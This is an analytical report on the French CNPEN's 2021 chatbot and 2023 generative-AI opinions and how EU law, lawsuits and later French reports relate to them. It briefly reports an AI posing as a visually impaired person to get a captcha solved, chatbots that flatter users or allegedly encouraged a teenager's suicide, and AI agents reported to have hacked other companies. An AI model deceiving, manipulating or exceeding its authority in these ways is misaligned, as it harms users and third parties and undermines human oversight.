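In 2021 the committee's main legal example was a California law, in force since July 2019, that required disclosure when a chatbot tried to sell something or influence a vote. French law had no equivalent. The European Commission had proposed a broader disclosure duty in April 2021, five months before the committee voted on its opinion, so the opinion was not the source of that proposal.

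Recommendation 2 has largely become law through the EU's AI Act, in a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt. Companies that break the rule risk a fine.

The committee had already explained that disclosure would not be enough, because some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even though they know what it is. It helps someone who might mistake a customer-service chatbot for an employee, but does little for a teenager who has deliberately downloaded an AI companion.

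### AI companions and young people

The committee warned in 2021 that constant conversation with a "virtual friend" could create dependence, especially in children. It also thought such chatbots could reassure people and help them respond to trauma. These chatbots have since become common. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of US teenagers said they had used one at least once.

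The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. At the end, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Results for adults also may not apply to children.

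In November 2026, a French expert commission raised a similar concern in *Protéger sans empêcher*, a report from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the state's advisory council on AI and digital technology. The commission found that flattery and excessive human likeness, particularly in AI companions, create a risk of emotional dependence, especially for minors. It reported that 92% of adolescents admit to spending more time on generative AI tools than they would like, though this does not necessarily mean they are dependent on them. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Hayes also lists emotional dependence among the risks to young people and argues that existing digital rules are poorly equipped to deal with these risks.

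The committee's view is that manufacturers must answer for chatbots, and lawsuits have since raised the same issue. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The ruling fits the committee's view, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided who was liable.

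In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the product. The committee's principle that users share responsibility for inappropriate use is compatible with such a defence. The committee did not say how the principle should apply to a child or to someone in crisis.

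The committee foresaw attachment, dependence and the danger of optimising for engagement, but it imagined chatbots that would insult people to keep them talking, whereas the main concern in 2026 is chatbots that flatter them. Its health advice was mainly about medical chatbots, and it did not discuss suicidal users who confide in a general-purpose one. Its recommendations include no age limit and no guidance on what a chatbot should do in an emergency. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users.

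The committee also largely missed the risk that people might let chatbots think for them. It worried about gullibility and about what pupils would learn from chatbots, but not about pupils who let a chatbot do their writing. The 2026 commission calls this a growing "cognitive debt", and cites MIT researchers as finding a 55% reduction in cognitive range when people write with chatbots. That study measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects on how people think.

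### Later use in France

The clearest use of the opinion is in the CNPEN's own *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), which cites it in the first footnote, in a passage on the progress of language models. In 2024 the ethics committee of the CNRS (COMETS) addressed some of the same issues in an opinion on people's attachment to "social robots", which called on researchers to be vigilant.

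Two members of the commission behind the November 2026 report, Serena Villata, one of its three co-chairs, and Célia Zolynski, belonged to the working group that drafted Opinion 3. The commission also describes emotional attachment to generative AI as a one-sided projection, which is close to the committee's argument. But that idea goes back at least to ELIZA, so the similarity does not prove that the commission took it from Opinion 3. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) traces the report to a different source, a debate that Macron opened on digital technology and democracy.

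The commission had more evidence to draw on than the CNPEN did in 2021. It held 55 hearings, and generative AI had 33 million users in France at the start of 2026. Its 18 recommendations are also firmer. According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), the commission wants strict limits on excessive flattery and human likeness from the design stage, and wants risks to be assessed before companies release generative AI to the general public. It also says that users and their families should not bear the burden of protection. The CNPEN had asked manufacturers to limit personification, but also to tell users to be vigilant.

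Progress on some of this advice has been slow. In 2021, the CNPEN asked public authorities to assess and regulate chatbots in toys, and the 2026 commission still treats AI toys as a new source of vulnerability. Macron has suggested going further than the CNPEN. On the day the commission delivered its report, Loupia (2026) reported in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* that Macron had said France should ban some uses of AI if they put children at risk.

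## What did it advise on generative AI?

On 20 February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister responsible for digital transition and telecoms, asked the CNPEN for advice on generative AI. The committee adopted its seventh opinion on 30 June, in what it called record time. Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum were the rapporteurs. Their working group heard seven people, including two from Google and one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but nobody from OpenAI or representing teachers or authors.

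The opinion contains 22 recommendations, 10 on design and research and 12 on governance. It concentrates on systems that write text. The committee expected generative AI to transform jobs, but considered that subject outside the opinion's scope.

### How a foundation model produces text

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge amount of unlabelled data. Developers can adapt it to many applications with little extra data. The CNPEN explains how they train one that handles text, roughly as follows:

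1. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are short strings of characters and not always whole words.
2. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. During training, tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors.
3. A mechanism called attention adjusts the weight of each token according to all the others.
4. In models like OpenAI's GPT series, the network learns to predict the next token from the ones before it.
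5. Developers refine the model on chosen examples, then train it further towards the answers that human annotators prefer.

The finished model writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 30% and "moon" 10%. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "moon" falls to 2%, and at 2 it rises to 19%. The committee wanted users to be able to change this setting according to how precise an answer they need. That would help only partly, because a low temperature favours likely text, which may still be false.

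The committee's explanation is misleading where it says that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, learns without being influenced by the order of the tokens. In practice, transformers also receive information about each token's position. Without it, they could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

### Truth and the absence of meaning

The committee held, as it had in its chatbot opinion, that a language model does not understand what words mean to people, and that readers supply the meaning. The model has learned correlations between tokens, including some tokens that have little to do with each other in the real world, so it can describe things that never happened.

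The committee gave the example of a conversation with Google's LaMDA. A user asked when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, and the system correctly answered that he had not. A few questions later, it said he had brought back samples of lunar rock.

Such errors may not matter in a poem, but they could be disastrous in advice on a critical decision. They are also hard to check, since a foundation model does not by itself cite sources. The committee feared that users would ignore the standard warning about inaccurate answers. It therefore asked designers to prefer good training sources, chosen by explicit criteria, and to question the use of machine-generated text, since one model's false statements could become training data for the next.

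A system's failure to grasp meaning is less closely linked to error than the committee suggested. A pocket calculator understands nothing and is rarely wrong, while people who understand a subject still make mistakes. How often a system errs on a given task is an empirical question, whatever one's view of whether it grasps meaning.

### Watermarks

The committee called it a major ethical problem that machine text is not distinguished from human text. It was thinking of disinformation, students' essays, and the need to trace a harmful text to someone who can be held responsible for it. It asked designers to build in watermarks and legislators to make them compulsory.

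A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. In a design by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the committee cites, a hidden rule labels part of the vocabulary "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. If the rule labels half the vocabulary green, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using at least 130 is below one in 10,000. In a text of 20 tokens, 13 green ones would be weak evidence of a watermark, since at least that many would appear by chance about 13% of the time.

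The committee wanted watermarks to withstand attempts to remove them. It also wanted them to be interoperable, so that one detector could recognise text from any company's system. It admitted that these aims are hard to reconcile and that no watermark is completely reliable, but still considered it necessary to require watermarking.

The EU's AI Act now contains such an obligation. Since 2 August 2026, providers of generative systems have had to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and non-compliant companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties. It is hard to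 say whether the opinion influenced the law, because the idea was already circulating. Grinbaum himself had argued for watermarks in a 2022 paper.

After Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, some critics argued that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the code's threshold is 200 tokens, or about 150 words (dispute summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Her reply is plausible, since a short text needs a stronger push towards certain words before a detector can find the pattern.

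A better criticism is that the marks do not help readers much. The committee wanted users to be able to tell machine text from human text, but readers cannot see Anthropic's watermark, and other companies are introducing their own. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that most people have no access to the detectors. The committee had asked public authorities to give teachers and students detection software, which would partly meet this objection. But a student could run an open model at home with the watermark switched off. The committee did not explain how its support for open models fits with compulsory marking.

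### Emergent behaviour

The committee defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger ones have. It was concerned that designers cannot predict such abilities. In one of its examples, GPT-4 posed as a visually impaired person to get someone to solve a captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. The committee called this only an "illusion" of lying.

Researchers disagree about how sudden these changes are. The committee cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues for the claim that emergent abilities appear only in very large models, but Schaeffer's team argues that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole sum rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, which can look like a new ability.

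The committee recommended that designers study a foundation model's behaviour before release, possibly with an independent "red team" that tries to provoke dangerous output, and publish the results when they release the model. This makes sense whether harmful abilities appear suddenly or gradually, because they matter in both cases. The committee did not say what result should stop a release.

### Bias, openness, languages and schools

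The committee also wanted designers to measure bias with standard tests and freely available evaluation data, and to publish the scores with the model. It was more wary of the filters that companies add to prevent harmful output, which it thought could amount to censorship. These filters depend on the company's instructions and often on poorly paid annotators, who may not share the users' culture. The committee asked designers to keep restrictions proportionate to proven risks, but it did want filters that discourage users from attributing human qualities to a model.

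The committee was convinced that language models benefit from openness, because outside researchers can find flaws faster and competition increases. It noted that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and that others released an equivalent about six months later. It therefore accepted open release, provided that designers recognise the risks of misuse and apply explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. It did not set out those criteria, which is a serious gap because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

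The committee also worried about the dominance of English. Even for BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a French public supercomputer, the training data was 30% English and 12.9% French, and the imbalance is often far greater in other models. A model might answer in French while drawing on ideas and values from English texts. The committee asked designers to respect the diversity of languages and cultures, and called for comparisons between multilingual and single-language models. It acknowledged that mixing languages helps models write better in languages with few written resources, such as Swahili.

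In education, the committee feared that pupils would get answers from a machine instead of learning to reason. It recommended that schools and universities consider introducing generative AI only after studies of its effects on teaching and on learners' cognitive development. But it opposed a ban and wanted teachers trained to handle the change. It noted that students around the world were already using these tools for essays.

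Two other proposals concern what France and Europe should build or measure:

- A common measure of environmental impact would cover making the equipment, training the model and answering each request. The committee cited a Stanford comparison of ten models, which found that providers did not report energy use and emissions consistently.
- A "sovereign" centre for research and training on AI, science and society would study effects that take years to appear. The committee gave no budget or legal form for it.

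The committee left more questions open on copyright. EU law lets developers mine publicly accessible works unless the rights holder objects. The committee asked whether this opt-out is adequate, since legislators had not foreseen systems that write new texts. It recommended research and talks between states.

### Legal and moral responsibility

Suppose a start-up uses a larger company's foundation model to build a tool that writes letters for tenants. The tool invents a legal deadline, and a tenant loses money by relying on it. Under the committee's recommendation, the larger company, which provided the model, and the start-up, which deployed the tool, would both be legally responsible. Moral responsibility would extend to the people who designed the model and developed the tool, even if no court could hold them liable.

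This prevents either company from blaming the machine for the mistake. It does not settle how much each should pay, and the larger company might argue that it never meant its model for legal advice. The committee also said that users share responsibility case by case, so a court might ask whether the tenant had ignored a warning.

The committee expected two draft EU directives to make compensation easier. In 2024, the EU adopted one, a revision of the rules on defective products that covers software. In 2025, the Commission abandoned the other, on civil liability for AI.

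### High risk under the AI Act

The CNPEN wrote in its opinion that it is "nécessaire" (necessary) to treat foundation models and generative systems on the market as high-risk under the AI Act. It made an exception for models released openly under a non-commercial licence, which would have only transparency and evaluation duties. The word "nécessaire" appears in both the first release of the opinion and the later edition. The CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* uses softer wording from the press release of 5 July 2023, which states that the committee "tend à considérer" (tends to consider) these systems high-risk.

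EU legislators instead wrote separate rules into the Act for general-purpose AI models, its term for what the committee called foundation models. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. An application built on a model is high-risk only if it is used for a high-risk purpose, so a tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk but one that writes advertisements is not.

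The legislators' approach seems better. A single high-risk category would have treated the advertising tool like the recruitment tool, and the systemic-risk rules address the committee's worry about unpredictable abilities more directly. The committee's proposal might also have delayed regulation. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

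The first major test of those powers concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

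Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research and the agents were being tested. The committee's proposal would not have closed this gap, since it also covered only models and systems on the market.

### "No logic", and what a prompt adds

The activity report also states that a generative AI system has "aucune logique ni compréhension" (no logic or understanding) of the words it uses, and that every user who enters a prompt adds to the machine's knowledge. Both statements come almost word for word from the CNPEN's press release, and neither matches the opinion exactly.

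A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the statement about prompts is wrong as a description of how models work. If someone tells a chatbot that a local shop closes at six, it can use that fact later in the conversation, but it does not learn it for other users. The company may store the conversation and use it in later training, depending on its policy and the user's settings, so the concern with entering confidential information is what the company keeps. The opinion makes only the narrower claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to improve it and that users became contributors to its development.

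In its opinion, the CNPEN wrote of a "total" lack of understanding in generative AI systems, but it also noted that large models show "reasoning", a word it put in quotation marks, when a user asks them to work step by step.

By late 2026, the claim about logic is untenable as a description of what AI can do. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. This is not true of a similar quantity, the determinant. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical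 step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the year's most important in computational complexity "for now". The models had no earlier proof to copy. A network can learn to reason validly even if, as a defender of the claim could say, its developers never programmed rules of logic into it.

Lean checks proofs without understanding them, so a correct proof does not show whether the model that wrote it understands it. The committee held that only humans can interpret words in the real world, and on that view even a brilliant proof has meaning only for its readers. Someone who thinks understanding means using concepts correctly in new situations would count the proofs as strong evidence that the models understand them. The committee did not answer this view.

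The committee was also too confident about the limits of the technology. It described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, as an "unattainable" horizon that let companies avoid concrete problems. Those problems were real, but progress since 2023 gives little support to the claim that such AI is unattainable.

### The Académie nationale de médecine

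The clearest documented use of the opinion is in *Systèmes d’IA générative en santé*, which the Académie nationale de médecine adopted on 5 March 2024 by 70 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The academy acknowledged that its description of generative AI drew largely on Opinion 7. It repeated the call to treat these systems as high-risk, although EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act three months earlier. It also recommended that the use of generative AI in health care respect the ethical principles in Opinions 3 and 7.

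The academy's report is weak evidence of independent support. Kirchner, the CNPEN's director, was one of its three authors, and all three rapporteurs of Opinion 7 sat in the academy's working group. The report repeats the mistake about the order of tokens. It also gives about 30% English and 13% French as typical shares of training data. These seem to be the figures for BLOOM, which the CNPEN had presented as unusually balanced.

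The academy differed from the committee on watermarking and adoption. It warned that lasting watermarks are difficult to put in text, though they can work well in images. The committee had urged businesses and public authorities to be careful about how fast they adopted generative AI, whereas the academy wanted its use to become widespread among health professionals, under human supervision, and said that doing without it would be unethical.
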